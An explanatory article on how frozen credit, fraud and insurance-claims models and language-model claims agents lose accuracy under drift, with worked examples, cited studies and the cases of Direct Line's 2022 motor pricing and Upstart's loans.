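# How frozen AI decision-makers degrade under drift in insurance and finance

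## What does it mean for a decision-maker to be frozen, and what can drift around it?

Lenders and insurers use AI systems to decide who gets a loan, which claims look fraudulent and how much to pay on a claim. The owner usually freezes such a system before it goes live. A *frozen system* is a deployed system whose learned parameters (the numbers that training fitted to past data) no longer change. Customers, fraud, prices, laws and company rules keep changing. *Drift* is any change after deployment that makes the conditions of use differ from those for which the developers built and tested the system. Changes in the cases or the rules can make a frozen system's decisions worse even if nothing inside the system breaks.

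### A lender's score and an insurer's agent

A *scoring model* is a statistical model that turns an application, transaction or claim into a number. A consumer lender's model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and credit history and returns a probability of default, say 3%. The lender then declines applicants whose probability is above a cut-off, or uses the probability to estimate its expected loss and price the loan. An insurer can use the same kind of model to estimate the probability that each claim is fraudulent, and send claims above some threshold to an investigator.

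Suppose the insurer also runs a *language-model agent*, a language model with instructions, documents and tools that let it carry out steps such as paying a claim. The agent reads the customer's account of the loss and the invoice in the claim file, finds the policy clause that applies, and either pays the claim or refers it to a person. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on claim files, splits this work into separate judgements about whether the claim satisfies each rule, whether it is payable, and how much is payable. The last step can be simple arithmetic. In an insurance task built to test agents in *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), the right payment is the amount claimed minus the deductible, capped at the current policy limit.

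Insurers already use systems broadly like this. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025. Software extracts the details from each invoice, models check the key fields against policy data, and staff handle uncertain cases. In Australia, Allianz uses several cooperating agents for food-spoilage claims, which surge after natural catastrophes. Processing time for claims under AUD 500 fell from about seven days to less than one, and experienced claims handlers still review possible rejections. These figures measure speed and volume, not how often the payments were correct.

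### What stays fixed when the weights do

A scoring model is little more than its parameters and the code that prepares its inputs, so freezing the parameters freezes nearly everything. An agent has more parts. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes one that helps an insurer decide whether to cover a business. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, both to make recommendations and to criticise them. The agent also includes prompt templates, a controller that manages the steps and calls in a human when the outputs fail to converge, a searchable database of the insurer's underwriting manual and past cases, and an audit log. Freezing the language model's parameters, which engineers call weights, fixes only the model.

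| Part | In a claims agent | Can it change while the weights stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The language model, with whatever insurance knowledge it absorbed in training | No |
| Instructions | The prompt: the agent's role, and when to refer a claim | Yes, when staff edit it |
| Policy documents | Policy wordings, claims manual, payment limits | Yes, when the firm loads a new version |
| Retrieval | The search that picks out passages for the case at hand | Yes, when staff alter the settings or add documents |
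| Tools | Payment system, customer database, document reader | Yes, whenever their operators update them |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier cases | Yes, possibly after every case |

Frozen weights therefore do not guarantee frozen behaviour. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists several agents that adapt without changing their weights, including one that extracts reusable lessons from experience and another that builds a library of skills. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) found, however, that most existing systems rely on hand-made configurations that stay static after deployment. Still, an insurer that describes its agent as frozen should say which rows of the table it means.

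The list of parts also shows where to find a *stale rule*, a superseded rule that the agent still holds or can retrieve. It may be in a manual that nobody replaced, an old copy in the search index, a note in memory, or the weights. The underwriting system described above retrieves the exact guideline text so that its recommendations need not depend on what the weights retain. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) likewise judges retrieval better suited than fine-tuning (further training of the model) to underwriting rules that change over time. It also cautions that its results depend on the prompts, the retrieval setup and the model, so changing any of these changes the system, even when the parameters stay the same.

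### Why firms freeze

A validation report describes one version of a system, so it would soon be out of date if the system's parameters changed every night. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, validation generally comes before a model's first use. That guidance is not binding and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers the lender's score but not an agent. *Guideline E-23* (2025), from Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has a wider scope and takes effect in May 2027. Under it, a change to a model's algorithms, parameters or supporting components should prompt a review, and firms should record each model's version, deployment date and approver. OSFI does not forbid models that reset their own parameters, but it counts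 them among the special difficulties of AI that monitoring has to handle.

Freezing also makes decisions repeatable. When a customer disputes a refusal months later, the firm has to reconstruct what happened, which is far easier if it can run the same version on the same inputs. A typical scoring model will return the same number, but an agent may not, since text generation can produce different answers to the same request, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes. Freezing therefore provides less repeatability for an agent, and the firm has to rely more on the log of what the agent retrieved and did.

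A system can stay frozen even after its owner knows that it is wrong. Banks in the European Union, for example, need a supervisor's approval before they make material changes to the models that set their capital for credit risk. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026) acknowledged that the volume of applications had led to long approval times and had delayed banks in fixing deficiencies, and it cut the number of changes that need prior approval.

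### Population shift, concept drift and a changed base rate

X stands for the features of a case, such as income and credit history, and Y for the outcome, such as default. P(X) describes how common each kind of applicant is, P(Y|X) is the probability of default for an applicant with given features, and P(Y) is the overall default rate, or base rate. A scoring model estimates P(Y|X) as it stood when the training data were gathered.

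*Population shift*, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Different people apply, but each kind of person is as risky as before. *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), so the same features now imply a different outcome. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the term more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, including population shift. The narrow sense is more useful to a lender because the two changes require different fixes.

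The base rate follows from the other two quantities:

P(Y) = Σ P(Y|X = x) × P(X = x), summed over every kind of applicant x.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) points out that P(Y), here the default rate, cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does. When the default rate rises, the lender still has to find out whether P(X), P(Y|X) or both changed.

Suppose a fifth of a lender's borrowers are thin-file, meaning they have little credit history. They default at 8% and everyone else at 2%, so the overall default rate is 0.20 × 8% + 0.80 × 2% = 3.2%. The frozen model has learned both rates correctly. The overall rate can rise to 4.4% in different ways.

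| Situation | Thin-file share | Thin-file default rate | Others' default rate | Total default rate | Frozen model's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| More thin-file borrowers | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Riskier thin-file borrowers | 20% | 14% | 2% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

When the share of thin-file borrowers doubles, the model's forecast for each borrower is still right, and its average forecast rises to reflect the new mix. The lender may want more capital or fewer such loans, but re-estimating the model would not help. When the default rate among thin-file borrowers rises to 14%, the lender keeps pricing their loans for an 8% risk until it re-estimates the rate for that group.

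Multiplying every forecast by 4.4/3.2, so that the average matches the new overall rate, produces wrong forecasts in both cases. If thin-file borrowers have become riskier, their forecast rises to 11% and everyone else's to 2.75%, which makes the average correct but both groups' forecasts wrong. If only the mix has changed, the average forecast was already correct at 4.4%, and the adjustment raises it to 6.05%.

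A correction from the base rate alone does work in one special case, *prior probability shift*. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines this as a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X|Y) unchanged. For example, there may be more defaulters, but the mix of borrowers among defaulters and among good payers stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that Bayes' theorem then converts the old probabilities into new ones once the new base rate is known. Neither change in the table is a prior probability shift, because thin-file borrowers made up half of all defaulters at approval but 73% after the change in mix and 64% after the change in risk.

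The example also shows that a score can get better by one measure while getting worse by another. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks bad cases above good ones, and *calibration* is how well its probabilities match observed rates. When the thin-file default rate rises to 14%, calibration fails for that group. Discrimination improves, because the group that the model already ranks as riskier has become riskier still. The chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer, counting ties as half, rises from about 0.65 to 0.73. A lender that monitored only discrimination would see an improvement and miss the calibration failure.

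Population shift is harmless to the forecasts here only because the model had both default rates right. *Shift Happens* notes that an imperfect classifier can do worse under population shift alone. If the model had put thin-file borrowers at 6% instead of 8%, its average forecast would have been 0.4 points too low at approval and 0.8 points too low after their share doubled, even though no borrower's risk had changed. Whether a change counts as population shift or concept drift also depends on what the lender records. If the data included income but nothing about credit history, the growing thin-file share would show up as a higher default rate at the same income, which for that lender would be concept drift.

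### Waiting for the outcome

Firms can see a rise in the thin-file share within days, because it appears in the applications. They commonly track such changes with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a current distribution has moved from a reference distribution. A rise in the thin-file default rate takes longer to detect, because borrowers must first have had time to default. This wait is an example of *outcome delay*, the time between making a decision and learning whether it was right.

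*PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025) cites a common definition of default as 90 days past due within 12 months of the loan. Suppose a lender trains a model in January 2026. The newest loans with final labels were made in January 2025. Review takes three months and the model goes live in April 2026, so the first loans it approves get their final labels in April 2027. That is 27 months after the newest loans in the training data were made.

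The delay before a decision's true outcome is known varies by business. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 12 to 36 months for credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives months to years for insurance claims and calls the interval a blind period. Population shift still shows in the features during this period, but no monitor that looks only at features can find concept drift that leaves P(X) unchanged.

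A lender that counts every loan not yet in default as good will also underestimate the risk of its newest loans, because some of their defaults have not happened yet. If the true 12-month default rate is 4.4%, and 40% of a year's defaults appear by month six, then six-month-old loans show a rate of 1.76%. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Drift or Immaturity?*, using US mortgages with a seven-year horizon. Classifiers trained on provisional labels like these underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of lending, with a median error of 59–66%. A lender can correct for this by dividing the observed rate by the share of defaults that should have appeared by now, which it estimates from older loans (1.76% / 0.4 = 4.4%). On the mortgages, this kind of correction cut the error by more than half after 2012, but by only 18–42% during the crisis of 2006–2012.

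An agent's errors may never surface. A default shows up in the lender's books, but an overpaid claim looks like any other paid claim. The insurer therefore has to estimate the error rate from an *audit sample*, a random set of finished cases that qualified reviewers decide again.

### When the rules move

Whether a claim payment is correct depends on rules, unlike whether a borrower defaults. The *written policy* is the set of rules that the firm has given the agent, and the *required policy* is the set that the firm now intends or the law now requires. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between them as every pairing of a situation and an action that one policy permits and the other does not. In its example, an airline means to compensate every delayed customer, but its written rule offers $50 only to those who also ask to change their booking. An agent that follows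 the rule literally gives the other delayed customers nothing.

Poor drafting caused that gap from the first day. *Policy drift*, a change in the rules that decide which action is correct, can cause a gap later, in documents that were once right. Suppose a customer claims AUD 480 for spoiled food, with a deductible of 50 and a limit of 500, and the agent correctly pays 430. The insurer then lowers the limit to 300. On the next identical claim, an agent with the old wording overpays by 130. If the insurer had raised the limit instead, the agent would have underpaid customers with larger claims.

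If the agent has the new limit in its context and pays 430 anyway, it has broken a rule, which Choi and colleagues call an execution failure. The insurer then needs a more reliable model, a clearer prompt or a hard check in the payment system. If nobody loaded the new limit, the agent has correctly followed an outdated rule, which they call an alignment failure. A more capable model would only apply the wrong limit more consistently. Choi and colleagues also note that tools for enforcing policy on agents are built on the assumption that the written policy is correct, so a compliance check against the old wording would pass every one of these overpayments. The distinction is less clear when the index holds both versions and the agent retrieves the old one. Their scheme counts this as an execution failure, although the easiest fix is to delete the old copy.

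Policy drift also affects trained classifiers. Webb and colleagues give the example that when tax law changes, so do the attributes associated with compliant taxpayers. For a model that learned compliance from past cases, this is concept drift, and correcting it requires new labelled cases. An agent that reads the rule from a document may need only the new document, provided the agent uses it.

### What behavioural alignment adds to accuracy

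Accuracy measures how often an agent's decisions are right. *Behavioural alignment* is how far its actions match what the firm, the law and fair treatment of customers require, including how it reaches those decisions. Allianz, for example, sends possible rejections of food-spoilage claims to a person. Under such a rule, an agent that rejected an invalid claim by itself would be accurate but would break the firm's rule. Accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed among customers. Two agents may each decide 95 claims in 100 correctly, but one may make its five mistakes at random while the other makes all five on claims from customers who write in a second language.

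Another reason to keep the two measures apart when the system is frozen is that accuracy is measured against an answer key written under the rules of a particular date. If the insurer lowers its limit but updates neither the agent nor the test cases, measured accuracy does not change, even though the agent pays the wrong amount on every claim the new limit affects.

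## How much accuracy do frozen credit, fraud and claims models lose?

Researchers measure how much accuracy a frozen model loses by training it on data from one period and testing it, without retraining, on later periods. Its score may drop from one period to the next because the later cases are harder for any model, so it is more useful to compare it with a model trained on newer data and tested on the same cases. Comparing a frozen model with its own earlier score and comparing it with a newer model can give quite different results, as they did in a recent fraud study.

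### A fraud detector that lost almost half its PR-AUC

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested a frozen fraud detector on the IEEE-CIS data, a public set of payment transactions. Ozechi sorted the transactions by time, trained the detector on the first 60% (354,324 transactions) and split the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags transactions that are separated from the rest after few splits. It doesn't use fraud labels, so it detects fraud only when the fraud looks unusual.

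Between the first window and the last, the frozen detector's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and its PR-AUC fell by 46%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one flagging threshold. *Precision* is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and *recall* is the share of fraudulent transactions that the detector flags. A detector that flags 100 transactions and catches 25 of 80 frauds has a precision of 25%, a recall of 31% and an F1 of 0.28. *PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds.

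Some of that loss has nothing to do with the detector. The fraud rate fell from 4.32% to 3.75%, and rarer fraud lowers precision even when the detector separates fraud from legitimate payments as well as before. At any threshold,

precision / (1 − precision) = fraud rate / (1 − fraud rate) × recall / false-alarm rate,

where the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate transactions that the detector flags. If the detector separates the two groups equally well in both windows, the last ratio stays the same at each level of recall. The fraud odds fell by 14%, from 0.0452 to 0.0390, so precision can fall by at most 14% at each level of recall, and so can PR-AUC. The lower fraud rate therefore explains less than a third of the 46%. The timing does not fit either. Fraud rose from 3.13% of transactions in the third window to 3.75% in the fourth, and the detector's scores went on falling.

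The later transactions were evidently harder for this kind of detector whenever it was trained, so age may not explain the rest of the drop. Ozechi also trained four new Isolation Forests, one on each later window, and scored each of them on all four windows. Across all five models, F1 fell by 24% to 30% and PR-AUC by 45% to 49%. The model trained on the third window scored 0.30 on the first window and 0.22 on the fourth.

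Ozechi's retrained detectors beat the frozen one by 6.4% to 9.5% on F1 and by 1.2% to 8.8% on PR-AUC, but their advantage did not grow over time. The model from the third window led by 0.03 in the first window and by 0.02 in the last. If the frozen model had been degrading, it should have fallen further behind.

Ozechi also trained a Random Forest, a collection of decision trees that does learn from fraud labels, on the same period and then froze it. Its *ROC-AUC* (AUC for short), the chance that it ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate payment, did not fall significantly in any window. AUC does not depend on the fraud rate, and when fraud is rare it can stay high even if precision falls among the top-ranked cases, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the Random Forest result gives little reason to think that the link between features and fraud changed much.

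### Credit models before and after 2008

A much longer test uses mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys home loans from US lenders. *The roles of short-term and long-term memory in credit scoring* (Sousa, Gama and Brandão, 2015) takes a scorecard built on loans made in 1999 and applies it unchanged to the loans of every year from 2000 to 2011. The frozen scorecard's Gini coefficient (2 × AUC − 1) declined gradually. The gap between its Gini and that of a scorecard rebuilt every year became much larger from 2007 and was most noticeable in 2009. The share of loans that fell 90 days behind within a year also rose, from 0.41% for loans made in 2006 to 1.35% for those made in 2008.

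This is the clearest case of decay in the public record, but the comparison favours the rebuilt scorecard. The version that scored 2008 loans was trained on 2007 loans and their one-year outcomes, many of which a lender would not have known until late in 2008. Sousa and colleagues concede that a fully realistic test needs a two-year gap between the training loans and the loans being scored. Lending standards also changed. From 2009 the data contain no loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620, and a narrower range of borrowers is harder for any scorecard to rank. That would lower the Gini of both scorecards, so it does not easily explain the difference between them.

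The same researchers had reached a milder conclusion two years earlier, when they won the BRICS 2013 data-mining competition, that a static model may be appropriate in stable phases. The competition asked for a credit model that could cope with gradual market change over a few years of business. Their entry scored each borrower, then adjusted the scores with a projection of the default rate and of economic conditions. The longest training period they tried gave the best results in the long run.

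Freezing a credit model did not measurably worsen its performance in one test on British personal loans. Sousa and colleagues report that Pavlidis and co-workers compared a continuously updated classifier with one built on 1993 data and never updated, using 92,258 loans accepted between 1993 and 1997. The updated classifier did no better, even though an earlier study had documented population drift in the same loans. Drift in the applicants therefore does not guarantee that a newer model will perform better.

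A model can also appear to lose accuracy over time when it was already less accurate at the start than its results on the fitting data suggested. Yoshida, Schiozer and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Out-of-Time Credit Scoring Model Risk*, studied loans to small businesses in Brazil, about 200,000 a month from 425 institutions. Twice a year from 2014 to 2017, they fitted one model to the whole banking system, one to each of the five largest banks and one to the remaining banks together. All were LASSO regressions, which discard weak predictors. They measured accuracy by the correlation between predicted and actual default. The bank-specific models beat the system-wide one in 46 of 48 comparisons on the loans used for fitting, but in only 26 twelve months later.

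Two models for one bank did especially badly, losing more than 40% of their correlation. But that loss had already appeared when Yoshida and colleagues tested the models on held-back loans from the same month as the training data, before any drift could occur. The models had fitted noise in their training data. A firm that compares last year's training score with this year's live score will mistake this overfitting for drift, so the baseline should always be a score on held-back cases.

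### Changed applicants or a weaker model?

Banks often track the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of good payers on the risky side of any one cut-off. In the thin-file example above, 50% of defaulters and 19% of good payers were thin-file at approval, so the KS was 31%. A large fall in KS usually triggers a review. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) describes how reviewers can find the cause by estimating what KS the model would have achieved in the old period if it had faced today's applicants.

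1. **Rule out chance.** The reviewer draws many random samples, with replacement, from the good payers and defaulters of each period, and recalculates the percentage change in KS every time. If the bank's limit is a 20% fall, the reviewer confirms a breach only when the whole 95% interval lies beyond it. In one of Wang's simulations KS fell by 20.5% but the interval straddled the limit, so the right response was to monitor more often.
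2. **Match the products.** The reviewer sets aside products or sales channels that exist in only one period. Each old loan in the remaining products gets a weight equal to its product's current share divided by its old share. If a product has gone from 70% of loans to 30%, its old loans count 0.43 times each. The reviewer then recalculates the old KS with these weights.
3. **Match the applicants.** If a large gap remains, the reviewer trains a second model to tell old applicants from current ones by their features. Suppose the two samples are equally large and this model gives an old applicant a 75% probability of being a current one. That applicant then counts 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 times. The reviewer recalculates the old KS again, using both sets of weights.
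4. **Attribute the remainder to the model.** A gap that survives both adjustments points to concept drift, a weaker ordering of borrowers, or a model that leaves out something that now matters.

Wang's simulated cases show how the adjusted figure settles the matter.

| What Wang changed | Old KS | Current KS | Old KS after reweighting | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two products swapped shares, 70:30 to 30:70 | 59.8% | 45.8% | about 46.5% | Product mix |
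| A high-risk group grew from 35% to 75% of applicants | 51.3% | 21.5% | 20.7% | Applicant mix |
| The score separated good and bad payers less well | 74.6% | 27.3% | 75.4% | The model |

In the first two rows, reweighting the old sample to resemble the new one gives nearly the current KS, so the model still ranks each kind of borrower as well as before. In the last row, reweighting barely changes the KS, so a shift in the mix of products or applicants cannot explain the fall.

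These are simulations in which Wang knew the answer beforehand, and a real portfolio would be messier. In the last case the features had the same distribution in both periods, so the second model should have had an AUC near 0.5, yet it reached 0.644. Spurious differences of that size could distort the weights. Reweighting also cannot make up for applicants unlike any in the old sample. Even if a change in applicant mix fully explains the decline, a model whose KS has dropped from 51% to 21% separates good from bad borrowers much less well, and the lender may want one with features that work better for the new group.

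### Why ranking can hold while probabilities go wrong

KS, Gini and AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so none of them can show whether a predicted 10% still means 10%. The difference is easiest to see in log-odds. If a model predicts probability p, its score is θ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that, after some change in the economy, the true log-odds are

α + β × θ.

The intercept α raises or lowers every borrower's risk together, while the slope β stretches or compresses the differences between borrowers. The predictions are right when α = 0 and β = 1. If only α changes, every probability is wrong, but AUC hardly moves because the borrowers' risk ranking stays the same. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) calculates that changing the intercept from −1.22 to +0.51 alters the attainable AUC by only 0.0034.

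Loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, show this pattern. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans made in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans made in 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The 2013 columns use loans held back from training.

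| Model | AUC, 2013 | AUC, 2016 | Brier, 2013 | Brier, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.652 | 0.659 | 0.127 | 0.175 |
| Logistic regression | 0.637 | 0.653 | 0.128 | 0.175 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.622 | 0.130 | 0.180 |

The old models did not get worse at ranking borrowers, and new models trained on 2016 loans beat them by only 0.008 to 0.016 in AUC. The old models' Brier scores did worsen, mostly because defaults became more common. Predicting each year's default rate for every borrower would have scored 0.132 in 2013 and 0.179 in 2016, because outcomes are harder to predict when the default rate is closer to half.

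A more direct test sorts borrowers into ten equal groups by predicted risk and averages the gap between predicted and actual default rates. For the 2016 loans, that gap was 7 to 8 percentage points. Shoeibi and colleagues then added one constant to every log-odds score, chosen so that the average prediction matched the actual default rate. This reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points without changing how borrowers were ranked. A lender could not have made this correction in 2016 because it uses defaults that had not happened yet.

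The rise in defaults may be partly an artefact. The file contains only loans that had reached a final status, and a default can close a loan long before a borrower who pays on schedule would finish. If the file ended before all the 2016 loans had closed, the share of defaults would be too high. The file doesn't include loan terms or an end date, so it can't be used to check this. The results also don't rule out concept drift. When Shoeibi and colleagues artificially changed some of the 2016 labels, their comparison with newly trained models showed a clear effect only for the largest change, which altered 9.2% of labels, and only for random forests.

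The failure is still expensive for pricing. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds, roughly the gap between average default rates of 15.6% and 23.3%, raises the true risk of a borrower with a predicted risk of 10% to 15.5%. On a $10,000 loan where the lender loses 60% of the balance in a default, the expected loss is then $930, but the price covers only $600. For a borrower with a predicted risk of 30%, the true risk is 41% and the shortfall grows to about $680. A lender that approves the best-ranked half of applicants would still pick the same people, but one that approves everybody below a predicted 10% would take on borrowers whose true risk is well above its intended limit.

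Retraining does not necessarily correct the overall level of a model's predictions. Xu followed Freddie Mac mortgages for early repayment, which usually happens when rates fall and borrowers refinance. One model was frozen from 2015, and another was retrained every January on the previous ten years of data. Between January 2016 and August 2025, the test for the overall level raised an alarm in 70 of 116 months for the frozen model and in 69 for the retrained one. Yearly retraining on ten years of history was too slow to track refinancing waves.

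Freezing lowered the slope. Over 2004–2015, the slope averaged 0.71 for a model frozen in 2003 and 0.875 for the retrained one, compared with 0.76 in the 2001–2003 reference period. The frozen model's slope was still within the 0.10 tolerance Xu had set in advance, and the main test for a weaker slope did not raise an alarm.

Xu's results also give a reason not to read much into a monthly AUC chart, because much of its movement can occur without any change in how scores relate to outcomes. Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of repayments, held the slope fixed and redrew at random which loans were repaid. This reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in the retrained model's AUC over 2004–2015, and 60% for the model frozen in 2003.

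The choice of measure can also create an apparent decline. *CredWise* (2026) describes a credit model trained on data from 2007–2016. From 2017 to 2018, its AUC barely changed, from 0.709 to 0.711, while its PR-AUC fell from 0.41 to 0.30. A lower default rate would produce this pattern, so the drop is weak evidence of decay. Decision thresholds can need adjusting even when a firm keeps retraining its model. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), models refitted on a growing history kept an AUC of 0.63 to 0.66, but the threshold that best balanced precision and recall changed from year to year.

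Large calibration failures are not universal either. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026) checked European banks' default models against outcomes. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, the share of lending to small and medium-sized companies with miscalibrated default probabilities was about 3% under realistic assumptions and 16.7% under the standard binomial test, and the share declined over time. The binomial test treats defaults as independent, so a bad year that hits many borrowers together can make a sound model look faulty. Banks adjust these models from time to time, so the figures don't describe strictly frozen models.

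Not all models decay, then. The 1999 mortgage scorecard fell well behind during a housing crash, but an updated classifier could not beat the static British one, and the LendingClub models ranked loans from 2016 as well as they ranked held-back loans from 2013. Predicted probabilities are more fragile than rankings, because a recession or a fall in interest rates can change every borrower's risk at once.

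### Insurance claims

It is hard to find public studies that freeze an insurance model of claim frequency, claim severity (the cost per claim) or claims fraud and score it on later years. The payment-fraud results above are a poor substitute, because stolen cards and inflated repair bills leave different traces and are discovered in different ways.

The closest work concerns *reserves*, the money an insurer sets aside for claims it has not finished paying. Insurers often estimate reserves with the chain ladder, which projects recent claims forward using the pattern in which older claims developed. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) examines what happens when claims start to settle faster or slower. A pattern fitted to all past data then gets the timing of future development systematically wrong. The paper proposes a correction that uses a single number to stretch or compress the old pattern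 in time, leaving total development unchanged. Its demonstration uses synthetic claims, so it shows how the error arises but not how common or large it is among real insurers.

The error can be large even when no claim has become more expensive. Suppose an insurer has usually paid half of a year's claims by the end of that year, and this year's claims will eventually cost 100 million. If a new automated process raises the share paid by year-end to 60%, the insurer will have paid 60 million. If it still assumes that this is half of the total, it will project 120 million and reserve 60 million when it needs 40 million. If staff shortages instead cut the share paid to 40%, the same assumption will lead it to project 80 million and reserve 40 million when it needs 60 million.

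Ranking claims correctly doesn't make a reserve accurate, because the reserve is the sum of their predicted costs. A severity model that ranked every open claim correctly by cost but underestimated each one by 10% would leave the reserve 10% short.

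## Which failures in lending and insurance have been traced to drift?

In 2022 the British insurer Direct Line underestimated how fast the cost of motor claims was rising, and its motor business went from a profit of £314.8 million to a loss of £77.2 million. Attributing such a failure to drift requires evidence that something changed after the firm set up its system and that the change made the system's predictions wrong. Direct Line has published enough to show both, and so has the US lending platform Upstart for loans from 2021 and 2022.

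| Case | What changed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Line's motor insurance, 2022 | Repairs and other drivers' claims became more expensive | Drift shown |
| Upstart's loans, 2021 to mid-2022 | Pandemic stimulus ended | Drift shown |
| UK banks' machine-learning models, 2020 | Unemployment rose and lenders granted payment relief | Drift plausible |
| Upstart's loan approvals, third quarter of 2025 | Economic signals worsened briefly | Another cause: model design |

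Drift is a plausible but unproven cause of a failure when conditions clearly changed and firms reported that their models performed worse, but didn't publish figures connecting the two. Other possible causes include coding errors and management choices.

Neither Direct Line's nor Upstart's system was strictly frozen. Direct Line revised its inflation assumptions during 2022, and Upstart regularly retrains its models. In both cases, conditions changed faster than the firm updated its system. A system that nobody updated would probably have done worse.

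### Direct Line's motor prices

An insurer prices a motor policy before it knows what the claims will cost, so it estimates the number of claims and scales up past costs per claim by forecast inflation. According to Direct Line Group's *Preliminary Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* (2023), the company went into 2022 expecting the cost per claim to rise slightly faster than its usual assumption of 3% to 5% a year, but it rose by around 14%. Supply problems and a lack of capacity made repairs slower and more expensive, drivers kept hire cars for longer, and used cars stayed expensive. This was concept drift, because the same accident to the same car now cost more.

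In a July trading update, Direct Line Group (2022) disclosed that claims had come in above the costs built into its prices and raised its estimate of the year's claims inflation to around 10%. Two weeks later, in Direct Line Group's *Half Year Report 2022* (2022), its chief executive reported that it was again selling policies at its target margins, based on the latest claims assumptions, but those assumptions also turned out to be too low.

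Outcome delay probably made the correction harder for Direct Line. The inflation it had failed to price came from claims managed by third parties, such as repairs arranged by another driver's insurer. Supply problems also delayed those claims, so the company learned late about the costs it had most underestimated.

The company's home insurance is a useful comparison because it operated in the same year under the same new pricing rules. In the table, the underlying claims ratio is the cost of the year's ordinary claims as a share of premiums, excluding major weather events. The combined ratio adds all other claims, commission and expenses, so a figure above 100% means an underwriting loss.

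| | Motor, 2021 | Motor, 2022 | Home, 2021 | Home, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying claims ratio | 72.9% | 90.9% | 55.7% | 60.9% |
| Combined ratio | 92.4% | 114.7% | 80.1% | 106.9% |
| Operating profit | £314.8m | −£77.2m | £141.8m | −£8.7m |

Claims inflation in home insurance was about 7.5%, as the company had assumed in its prices. Home insurance still made a loss, mainly because of storms, subsidence and a December freeze. With normal weather, its combined ratio would have been 94.7%. Jon Greenwood, the acting chief executive by early 2023, wrote in *CEO's review* that the company had priced home policies ahead of inflation, whereas the rise in motor claims was "not reflected in our pricing".

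The wrong forecast explains only part of the motor loss. If "slightly above" 3% to 5% meant 6%, then with the same premiums and number of claims, the underlying claims ratio would have been 90.9% × 1.06 / 1.14 = 84.5%. On this rough calculation, unforeseen inflation accounts for about 6 points of the ratio's 18-point rise. New rules from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, had also lowered renewal premiums, and drivers made more claims than during the lockdowns of early 2021. Direct Line attributes a £259 million fall in motor profit to prices that did not reflect claims inflation, but also names the other two causes in the same passage.

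Other motor insurers had the same problem. EY's *UK motor and home insurers expect to make largest annual loss* (2022) forecast a combined ratio of 115% for the whole UK motor market in 2022, up from 97% in 2021. *Admiral profit falls amid accelerating claims inflation* (Cunha, 2022) reports that Admiral's combined ratio rose from 75.2% in the first half of 2021 to 96.7% a year later. Admiral blamed used-car prices and repair costs too. Its ratio worsened by 21.5 points and Direct Line's motor ratio by 22.3, although the two figures cover different periods. Admiral stayed below 100% because it had started with a much wider margin, so the size of a firm's loss is a poor guide to how much drift it faced.

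Direct Line raised its prices, assigned more staff and resources to motor pricing, and planned to use more of its own claims data in its pricing models. It also arranged for a reinsurer to take a 10% share of its business from January 2023, and it paid no final dividend. It still expected policies sold in 2022 and early 2023 to reduce its 2023 earnings, because it could not reprice them until renewal.

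The inflation forecast, which people choose, went out of date, but what the models had learned may still have been accurate. The results don't show whether Direct Line's models became worse at telling risky drivers from safe ones.

### Upstart's loans after the stimulus

Upstart's models estimate the default risk of online loan applicants, and banks use them to approve and price the loans. Investors then buy many of the loans. According to Upstart's *Form 10-K* for 2022, its annual filing with the US securities regulator, the models used more than 1,500 variables and were trained on 44.4 million repayment events. But most of that data came from years of steady economic growth or from the pandemic, when government stimulus supported borrowers.

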